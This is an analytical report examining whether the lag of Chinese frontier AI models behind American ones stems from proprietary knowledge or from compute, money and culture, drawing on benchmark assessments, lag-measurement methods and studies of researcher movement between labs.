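# Whether US and Chinese frontier AI labs differ mainly in budget, hardware and culture rather than proprietary knowledge

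## What exactly is the claim?

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. Most of these labs are in the United States or China. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, covers the five largest American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). In China, the technology groups Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), ByteDance and Baidu compete with younger specialists: DeepSeek (which grew out of a hedge fund), Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. American models are ahead, by six to nine months according to the writer Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. People who follow the field disagree about why the gap exists and why it is not larger. American labs might know things that Chinese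 labs do not, or they might have more chips, more money or a better way of working.

### The exchange

In early 2026, Lex Fridman asked two guests on episode 490 of his podcast whether Chinese or US companies were winning. The guests were Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models from scratch, and Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI. In the episode's transcript, *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, Raschka replies that no company will have a technology that no other company has, mainly because researchers keep changing jobs. He expects "budget and hardware constraints" to separate the companies, and he doesn't expect one winner to take everything.

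Lambert agreed that ideas move freely, but added that human effort and organisational culture limit what a lab can do with them. His example was Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.5 and programming tool Claude Code were then widely discussed in the industry. He credited the company's long-standing bet on code and its organisation, which at least looked less chaotic than those of its rivals.

Raschka's answer took about a minute of a conversation that Raschka, in *State of AI 2026 with Sebastian Raschka, Nathan Lambert, and Lex Fridman*, timed at four and a half hours, so it would be unfair to treat it as a finished theory. Both men also qualified it later on. Lambert allowed that one lab could still take the whole market if it found "some algorithmic secret" that set off a self-reinforcing lead. Raschka called training data one of the most closely guarded secrets in the business, for legal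 reasons. Still, the exchange contains an argument, and it has four steps:

1. Ideas spread quickly between labs, because the people who have them change employers.
2. Chips and money do not spread that way. A lab that hires a rival's researcher does not get the rival's data centre.
3. Culture decides how well a lab uses its ideas and its resources.
4. So no lab will win by technology that it alone has.

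The argument depends mostly on the first step, and especially on the word "quickly". If an unpublished method took six to nine months to reach China, every secret would still get out eventually, as Raschka expects, but the delay could account for the whole American lead. The fourth step would then be true even though the labs still differed in what they knew.

Fridman asked about two countries, but Raschka answered about companies in general. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic carries ideas from one American lab to another, not to a Chinese lab such as DeepSeek. Raschka's Chinese example was Moonshot building Kimi on DeepSeek's architecture (the arrangement of a model's parts), an idea that passed between two Chinese labs because DeepSeek had published it. Neither case shows that know-how travels from the United States to China.

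### How a frontier model is made

Labs start building a model by collecting text and splitting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lambert put the training sets of smaller research models at 5 to 10 trillion tokens and Qwen's at up to 50 trillion, and said closed labs were rumoured to use 100 trillion. Labs discard most of the text they collect. To choose what to keep, researchers take small samples from many sources, train small models on different mixtures, test them, and use a regression to estimate the best mixture for the full run. If a lab changes which tests it prioritises, for example from general knowledge to programming, it has to redo the mixture.

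The next step is pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. This takes a lot of compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Researchers measure compute in single operations (FLOP) or in equivalents of a named chip. As compute and data grow, prediction error falls along a regular curve called a "scaling law".

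Post-training then teaches the model to reason, use tools and follow instructions. In the method that changed most in 2025, the model tries a problem with a checkable answer many times, a program grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Training on human ratings of style and helpfulness usually comes last. Post-training used to take little compute compared with pre-training, but Lambert recalled that xAI used about as much for each when it made Grok 4.

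Public cost figures for these runs tend to leave out the experiments that come before them. The best-known example is DeepSeek's $5.6 million. Allen explained in written testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives that this figure covers the chip-hours of one successful pre-training run, priced at $2 each. It excludes the hundreds of experiments through which DeepSeek learned how to do the run, as well as post-training and the cost of serving users.

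Lambert reckoned that many organisations could afford the $1 million to $10 million needed to train a model, while serving a model to millions of users takes billions of dollars of compute. Chips that are serving users can't run experiments at the same time, so labs have to divide their compute between the two. Epoch AI therefore counts the compute that a lab uses for research and for serving, whoever owns the chips. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but guesses that less than half of Google's total went to DeepMind's models and research.

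The leading American labs mostly sell access to their models, while many Chinese labs release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Lambert said Chinese labs do this partly because American companies worried about security will not pay for a Chinese service. Open weights do not include the training data or training code. Lambert's own institute publishes those too, which is rare.

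### Four kinds of knowledge

Raschka used "technology" and "ideas" interchangeably to cover at least four different things, some of which transfer much better than others when people change jobs.

Published ideas spread easily between labs, because anyone can read the papers and no one has to change employer. DeepSeek, for example, described multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory a model needs to handle long texts, and GRPO, a training algorithm that scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same problem. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* credits a culture of openness with spreading this sort of knowledge among the makers of open-weight models.

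Unpublished techniques are those a lab could write down but chooses not to. Lambert gave a possible example. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2, a minor update, its scores on long documents rose from roughly 30% to 70%, and people wondered whether the company had found an algorithmic change. Raschka's argument best fits this kind of knowledge, because one engineer can remember a technique and describe it to a new employer.

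Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but have not written down, such as judging which experiments are worth running. People can learn some of it only by using the hardware. Lambert's institute does most of its pre-training on 1,000 to 2,000 chips, and he said that runs on 10,000 or 100,000 fail in quite different ways, and that at the top of that range at least one chip is almost always broken. A new hire can bring some of this experience, but if the skill depends on a team that has learned to work together, one person who leaves will not take much of it with them.

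The last kind is knowledge built into data, code and models. According to Lambert, most people who make a difference at a frontier lab do it by improving the data, or by making everyone's experiments run 5% faster. Years of such work end up in files that nobody could memorize. A rival can still get at the results by downloading open weights or by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of that model's ability.

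People can benefit from a lab's data preparation by using its model, without seeing the data. In a small experiment, Raschka took a base version of Qwen 3 that solved about 15% of the problems in a mathematics test. After 50 steps of post-training, which took minutes, it solved about 50%. He concluded that the base model already had the ability. Lambert was suspicious of the result because Qwen had probably seen nearly identical problems in training. Under either explanation, Raschka benefited from work Alibaba had already done in preparing the data.

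### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations are hard to separate. Experiments produce new knowledge, and more compute lets a lab run more of them in parallel, as *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) stresses. Wang notes that American labs attract researchers from China with higher salaries and access to more chips. A shortage can also produce knowledge. Hugging Face thinks limited compute probably pushed Chinese labs towards their more efficient designs. So finding that American labs know more would not settle much. The informative cases are those in which one factor changes and the others stay roughly the same.

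If proprietary knowledge were the main cause of the gap, labs with equal compute would produce models of very different quality. The gap would close after a paper, a defection or a model release, even if no lab's chips changed, and a lab with a new method could keep it secret for a long time. The early record of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, does not fit this pattern. OpenAI made the first one, o1, and did not publish its method. Within months, DeepSeek released R1, which performed at or near the best level of the day. This is only one case, and other secrets may have lasted longer.

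If compute were the main cause of the lag, model quality would depend mainly on how many chips a lab can put into one project. A country's total would matter less, since, as AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes, both countries' chips are split among many companies. The lag should also respond to export controls, the US and allied rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that with a complete ban and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026, and that approving exports of one Nvidia chip, the B30A, would shrink this advantage dramatically. If the compute explanation is right, such an approval should bring Chinese models closer to American ones once Chinese labs had installed the chips and trained on them.

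Rough arithmetic suggests that compute cannot explain everything. Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If China's stock also triples each year, China needs two years to reach the level the United States has today, but the models are much less than two years apart. This is only a hint, because national totals are a poor guide to single labs, but it suggests that something is narrowing the gap. Compute also doesn't easily explain the ranking inside the United States. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged DeepMind to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic in programming work by AI agents, although no company owned more compute than Google, and xAI had agreed to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic.

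Money and compute are hard to separate in the United States, where labs can use one to buy the other. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend this year with Alibaba's $53 billion over three years, and most readers will take this as a comparison of chips. Chan, in testimony to the House select committee on China in April 2026, listed compute and capital as separate constraints on Chinese companies. The distinction is useful because export controls stop even a well-funded Chinese lab from freely buying the best chips. If a lack of money were holding Chinese labs back, Alibaba and ByteDance should be well ahead of start-ups like Moonshot, and a big funding round should shorten a lab's lag. If the obstacle were chips, that funding would do little until the lab found hardware to buy.

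If culture explains the differences between labs, those with similar chips, budgets and ideas should still drift apart, and a lab's results should change after a reorganisation or a change of leadership. Meta is the usual example. It owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet its Llama models had lost their standing, which Lambert blamed on internal politics and misaligned incentives. But observers usually infer a lab's culture from its results. Lambert called OpenAI chaotic but also very good at delivering. He described Anthropic's success with code as the reward for a deliberate bet, while Raschka, later in the same conversation, doubted that Anthropic had planned to work on code at all and thought it had found a comfortable niche. A proper test would require a description of how each lab works, written by someone who didn't yet know which models would turn out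 well.

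## How far behind are Chinese models?

The lag is the time between an American model reaching some level of capability and the first Chinese model reaching it. The most detailed measurement comes from the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, and put the lag at about eight months. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

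### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The table shows the percentage scores of V4 Pro, two American models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested two months later.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
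| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
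| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 | 98 |

Averaging these percentages would be misleading, because a point on a hard test can mean much more than a point on an easy one. CAISI instead adapted item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

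p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A program fits the abilities and difficulties to the recorded successes and failures, weighting the five fields equally. On the resulting single scale, every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, with margins of error just under 30 points. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

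To convert the gap in scores into months, CAISI plotted each country's best models by release date, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models in all. It fitted a straight line for each country and measured how much earlier the American line had reached a given score.

One objection is that outsiders can't check the tests that matter most. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and few people have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it used. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the six public tests of software, science and mathematics. It fell far behind only on the two private tests and the hacking challenges, and CAISI had to estimate its hacking score from a subset of the tasks. A reader who distrusted all three results would place V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6, which was then about two months old. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks gave the same impression.

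But the questions in public tests are online, so they can end up in training data, and the mathematics tests are now too easy to separate the models (all four score above 90%). CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. DeepSeek's own technical paper puts V4 about three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

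On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Eight months is therefore at the high end of the estimates for that spring, but not implausible.

### A gap of 2.7%

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives a very different impression. In March 2026, the leading American model, Claude Opus 4.6, was only 39 points, or 2.7%, ahead of the leading Chinese one, Dola-Seed 2.0 (Rogelberg, 2026, *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, Fortune). The scores come from Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings.

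On a chess-style rating scale, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Expressing the lead as 2.7% means very little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the gap would shrink to about 1.6% even though the votes were the same.

The two results are also compatible because the benchmarks measure different things. Arena voters mostly judge single answers to their own questions, and many models now answer those well. PortBench requires a program that passes hidden tests. A model can be nearly as pleasant to talk to as its rival and still fail far more often at long technical jobs.

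The 39-point gap may even represent a similar lag in months. In May 2023 the best American model had a little over 1,300 points, and the 2.7% figure implies that the best one in March 2026 had around 1,450 to 1,500. Scores therefore rose by at most 200 points in 34 months, or at most about six points a month. At this pace, American models need more than six months to gain 39 points. This estimate is crude because scores did not rise evenly, but it shows that a small percentage gap can amount to a lag of half a year.

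Other percentages in the news need the same caution. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. The gap may well be narrowing, but neither percentage can be converted into months without knowing how fast scores on the underlying test usually rise.

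### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cybersecurity. Those are lags of about six months and four months. Z.ai had rated the model's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

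A month later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and the gap seemed to have almost closed. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026). All three American models were less than two months old. K3 also came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking by an outside company, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

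However, Moonshot had chosen the benchmarks. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 were tests of vision or agents (models that work through many steps with tools), and none covered cybersecurity or advanced mathematics. When Epoch AI tested K3 on its FrontierMath problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

The cybersecurity results were worse. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested K3 together within a week of its announcement. One of the two tests described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and asks it to build the most powerful attack it can from each. K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious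 outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 did not achieve this for any of the flaws, while the best American models achieved it for 20 on average.

The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven of ten.

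These were preliminary tests in one field, and the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. K3 was a clear advance on GLM-5.2, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the attack. Moonshot's results and the government tests can both be accurate, since K3 was close to the frontier in the kinds of work that Moonshot reported but far behind it in offensive hacking.

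### Different ways of counting months

People who agree on the scores can still get very different lags. They usually measure the lag as the time since an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does now. Models rarely have identical scores, so analysts can either use the release dates of the American models that scored just above and below the Chinese one, or fit trend lines and measure the distance between them.

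scaling01 tried both for K3. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, the neighbouring models implied a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months and the trend lines 2.9 months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the neighbouring models implied 4.4 to 5.3 months and the trend lines 6.1. Epoch AI's index resembles CAISI's scale, but also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. It is probably the better guide to general ability, although K3's score on it was still provisional.

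The gap can also be measured forward, as the time Chinese labs will need to match today's best American model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 projected that the Chinese trend would reach the same level 11 months later, in March 2027. This lag is longer than the backward-looking one because American scores on that index were rising faster than Chinese ones. Estimates based on one Chinese model in one week of July therefore ranged from about one month to almost a year.

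The lag also depends on when it is measured. A country's lag is smallest on the day one of its labs releases a new best model, then grows by a month every month until the next one. CAISI's figures for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 date from around the time of release, so they show the lag close to its smallest. The time between new best models was short in 2026, since DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot each had the best Chinese model at some point within about three months.

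### The nine-month estimate and newer tests

A higher figure for the gap, "up to nine months", began to circulate in late November 2026. It appears in the headline of a Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). The wording "may fall behind" makes this a forecast, and no test published that autumn seems to have measured a nine-month lag.

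The nine-month estimate was probably based on a report from the day before, the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with Z.ai's and Moonshot's plans. Z.ai had meant to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but might now need until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. A US rule restricting such access had taken effect on 19 November. If several Chinese labs slowed down like this while American labs kept their pace, the lag would grow by some months, so nine months is a plausible guess for 2027.

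The newest tests show no such increase yet. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released in October, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, released four months earlier. Neither model completed the hardest network, so the results there don't show which is stronger.

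Epoch AI's cybersecurity index shows a somewhat longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. For general use, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimates a lag of four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would not reach the level of Mythos Preview before the very end of 2026, but K3.1 Pro matched a later Mythos model in October, though only in hacking. This doesn't refute the projection, which concerned general ability, but it is a reason to distrust straight-line projections based on a handful of models. All of these tests came too early to show any effect of the November rule. For now, four to eight months is a fair range for the lag during 2026.

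### Why the lag depends on the task

The gap also varied by task before the 2026 models. In November 2025, CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. It roughly matched GPT-5 on a broad knowledge test (89.3% against 89.8%) and scored slightly higher on one mathematics test, but on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40% to GPT-5's 73.5%.

The tests themselves explain part of the pattern. When every model scores above 90%, real differences in ability barely show in the scores. Labs also know which public benchmarks customers look at and can train for them. This would explain why V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 16 points behind on the private PortBench, although both involve programming. But PortBench is also harder, so the wider gap doesn't prove that V4 Pro was trained for the public test.

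Long tasks also magnify small differences between models. Suppose one model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and another 97% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job. Over 32 steps, the first model succeeds 72% of the time and the second 38%. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, so the effect is usually weaker than this, but it helps explain why K3 could look so good on short coding problems and struggle with a network attack.

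Labs also have different priorities. scaling01 found that K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and beat every other model at designing web pages. Distillation might pass on some skills better than others.

### What the months leave out

All these estimates use release or announcement dates, but labs have their models earlier. From 24 February 2026, Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview, which the company announced six weeks later. If American labs spend longer on safety testing than Chinese ones, as scaling01 believes, public dates understate the American lead by perhaps a month. They understate it by more if American labs withhold their best models altogether. Test scores also don't account for how much computing power a model uses to achieve them. K3 is probably larger than Opus 4.8, so its higher scores on some tests are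 less impressive than they sound.

The figures from UK AISI and Epoch AI could also overstate China's lag, because they compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. If a Chinese company has a better model whose weights it does not publish, the true lag is shorter.

These corrections would not explain why the lag exists. A six-month lag would look the same whether a Chinese lab had spent that time waiting for chips, for an unpublished method to reach it, or for an American model whose outputs it could train on.

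tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make a related point. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, distillation, returning researchers and espionage. They would rather know what would happen to the gap if American labs slowed down. A Chinese lab that relied on its own resources would keep improving and catch up, while one that depended on American models would soon slow down as well.

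A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader improves. scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long as the leader can. If American progress became twice as fast and Chinese models could still handle tasks only a third as long, the lag would fall to three months, even though the relative gap in capability would be the same.

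## Do researchers who change jobs carry the knowledge with them?

Raschka's argument depends on researchers changing labs often and taking enough knowledge with them that no lab can keep a method to itself for long. Researchers at American labs often move between them. But Chinese labs are only four to eight months behind, and job changes could explain that only if people left American labs for Chinese ones soon after learning something new. Only a few senior researchers are publicly known to have made such a move.

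### Between American labs

The best figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 60% of the people who left DeepMind over the previous year joined one of three direct rivals, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

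Other labs lose people more slowly. In 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left, and Anthropic hired 22. These ratios are high partly because the companies are growing by about 97% and 152% a year. Together, the figures imply that OpenAI's yearly departures equal about a fifth of its staff at the start of the year, and Anthropic's about 7%. These estimates are rough because the growth rates and the ratios probably cover different periods. One person can pass on an idea, so even 7% a year creates many chances for a secret to leak. Still, knowledge probably flows into Anthropic faster than it flows out, and Raschka's picture of constant rotation omits this advantage.

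Some researchers who move are very senior. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models and helped invent the transformer architecture behind most language models, left for OpenAI. The same week John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, announced a move from DeepMind to Anthropic. A month later Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, a start-up she had co-founded, and within days there were reports that she was rejoining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

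Business Insider (2026) reports that Jumper has a year of garden leave, during which he stays on the payroll but can't start work for a rival. By the end of that year, much of what he knows about DeepMind's current methods will be out of date, although his judgement should still be valuable.

### What a person can carry

Besides techniques, researchers can take the results of failed experiments, which labs rarely publish. Suppose a lab tries 20 changes to its training method and finds that one of them helps. A researcher who leaves can tell the next employer which 19 to skip. This saves time and compute, so it should help a lab that is short of chips the most.

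Researchers also bring their judgement, and the most sought-after ones can recruit other scientists, as Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) points out.

A researcher who changes jobs leaves behind the computing cluster and, unless someone steals the files, the code and training data. Most of the team stays too, though a well-known researcher can draw some former colleagues to the new lab. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him to Anthropic.

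A new start-up may eventually show how much researchers' knowledge is worth without their former lab's resources. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a 27-year veteran, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop. Few groups can know more about how Google builds its models, but they left without Google's data centres. If Raschka is right, they will need to raise a great deal of money before they can use that knowledge to compete.

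### Between Chinese labs

DeepSeek's technical report on V4 marks 10 of nearly 300 contributors as having left the company, as TechNode (2026) reported in April. That is only about 3%, but at least five core researchers had left since the middle of 2025 for Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*.

LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* names several researchers who left DeepSeek. Wang Bingxuan, a core author of the company's first language model, went to Tencent. Ruan Chong, who worked on multimodal models (which handle images as well as text), went to DeepRoute.ai. Guo Daya, a core author of the reasoning model R1, also left. All three were among the 31 people who signed all of DeepSeek's first five papers. The company therefore lost about a tenth of its most consistent contributors, three times the rate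 for the V4 list as a whole.

Senior people also leave the big technology groups. Zhou Chang moved from Alibaba to ByteDance and became one of the leaders of Seed, the department that develops ByteDance's models, according to The Information.

Raschka's premise therefore looks sound within China too, although the figures come mainly from one company. The premise matters less there because Chinese labs publish so much.

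### From American labs to Chinese ones

Wu Yonghui made one of the two best-known moves to China. *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies* (Osawa and Victor) says he spent 17 years at Google, where he became a vice president and one of the main researchers on Gemini. TechNode reported in February 2025 that he had joined ByteDance to run foundational research at Seed, answering directly to the chief executive.

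Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent. On 17 December 2025 Tencent named him its chief AI scientist and put him in charge of new departments for AI infrastructure and language models, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. He then recruited others, including Wang Bingxuan from DeepSeek. In July 2026 Yonglong Tian, who had worked at Google and OpenAI, joined Tencent and later became its head of multimodal models under Yao, according to TechNode (2026).

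Yao's first months at Tencent give some idea of how long it takes to turn experience into a model. At OpenAI he had been a core contributor to two early agents, Deep Research and Operator. According to LabIndex's *Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨)*, his team at Tencent began fully rebuilding the company's training systems in February 2026 and produced a new model, Hy3-Preview, in under three months. So Yao could not bring OpenAI's systems with him, but Tencent had Hy3-Preview within about five months of appointing him. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the model came from what he had learned at OpenAI and how much came from Tencent's own engineers and chips.

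Researchers also move from Chinese labs to American companies. Qiao Siyuan followed Wu from Google to ByteDance in early 2025 and left for Meta the same year, according to TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance's Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025). Jiang Lu, who had led a video project at Google, joined ByteDance in 2024 and then went to Apple. Both could tell their new employers how a leading Chinese lab works.

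Many more could follow Wu and Yao. Half of the researchers at Meta's new superintelligence lab are from China, according to a leaked list reported by The Economist. But most of the senior people in that pool seem to have stayed in the United States so far.

If know-how from American labs were what Chinese labs lacked most, ByteDance and Tencent should have pulled ahead of their domestic rivals. ByteDance did have the top Chinese model on Arena in March 2026, a year after Wu arrived, but it is also one of the richest companies in the field. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot had the strongest Chinese results in the harder tests by CAISI and UK AISI. This is weak evidence, because the testers may not have tried the best models from ByteDance and Tencent, and the three smaller labs may employ people from American labs whose moves went unreported.

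### The careers of DeepSeek's authors

Two studies from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, looked at the careers of the people behind DeepSeek's models. The first, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, to look up the 223 researchers named on the company's first five papers, and found affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 (55%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, and 49 (24%) had spent time at an American one. Most of the 49 had stayed in the United States for just a year.

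The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update added two papers, including the one on V4, and brought the number of authors to 356. The results barely changed. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had been only at Chinese institutions, and 80 had some American affiliation. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, and a longer stay in the United States did not make people more likely to remain there.

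Zegart and Johnston describe this as a one-way transfer of knowledge to China. That is reasonable for university training, but students don't learn OpenAI's unpublished methods by earning a doctorate at an American university. Of the 65 American institutions listed in the first study, only Google trains frontier models. Only one author is listed with Google, as a current affiliation, so that person may well have moved from DeepSeek to Google.

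The list also includes unlikely employers for language-model researchers, such as Pfizer, Amgen, Boston Children's Hospital and Zero to Three, a charity for infants and toddlers. This is probably because OpenAlex sometimes merges people who have the same name. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, checked the catalogue against the publications of 2,700 researchers, a third of them Chinese, and found that it was unreliable at telling apart people with the same name. Under "Zhang, Zhiguo" they found three unrelated sets of institutions, probably belonging to three people. Shared names cause confusion within AI too, where at least two researchers are called Yao Shunyu, one of whom left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025.

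The Hoover study may have made this mistake with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. It counts him among the researchers who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but published accounts of his life describe an education and career in China.

Mistakenly merged records give foreign affiliations to people who never left China, so the true share of authors with purely Chinese careers could be well above 53.5%. The share could also be lower, because OpenAlex can split one person's record in two, which may hide a period abroad. DeepSeek's author lists also include people who label data or handle legal compliance, who made up almost a quarter of the names on the V3 paper and may be less likely than researchers to have studied abroad. Only ten of the 31 people who signed every paper had purely Chinese records.

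Even with these errors, the study makes it unlikely that knowledge from American labs reached DeepSeek mainly through job changes. R1 appeared within months of OpenAI's o1, and none of the American affiliations in the first study is with OpenAI. OpenAlex takes affiliations from publications, so it could miss someone who worked at a secretive lab and published nothing. But unless it missed several such people, DeepSeek must have worked out the method itself or learned it some other way, such as from published research or the outputs of American models. In that case, OpenAI could not keep its lead in reasoning models to itself, as Raschka says, but not for the reason he gives.

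### Fewer researchers are moving to the United States

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Arrivals a year earlier were therefore still at about 55% of their 2017 level, so about half of the total decline happened in the last year.

The 89% figure covers arrivals in the United States from all countries, so it doesn't show an exodus. Rogelberg notes that more AI researchers still enter the country than leave it. The United States also has more AI talent than any other country. The figure doesn't measure moves between frontier labs either, since most AI researchers don't work at one.

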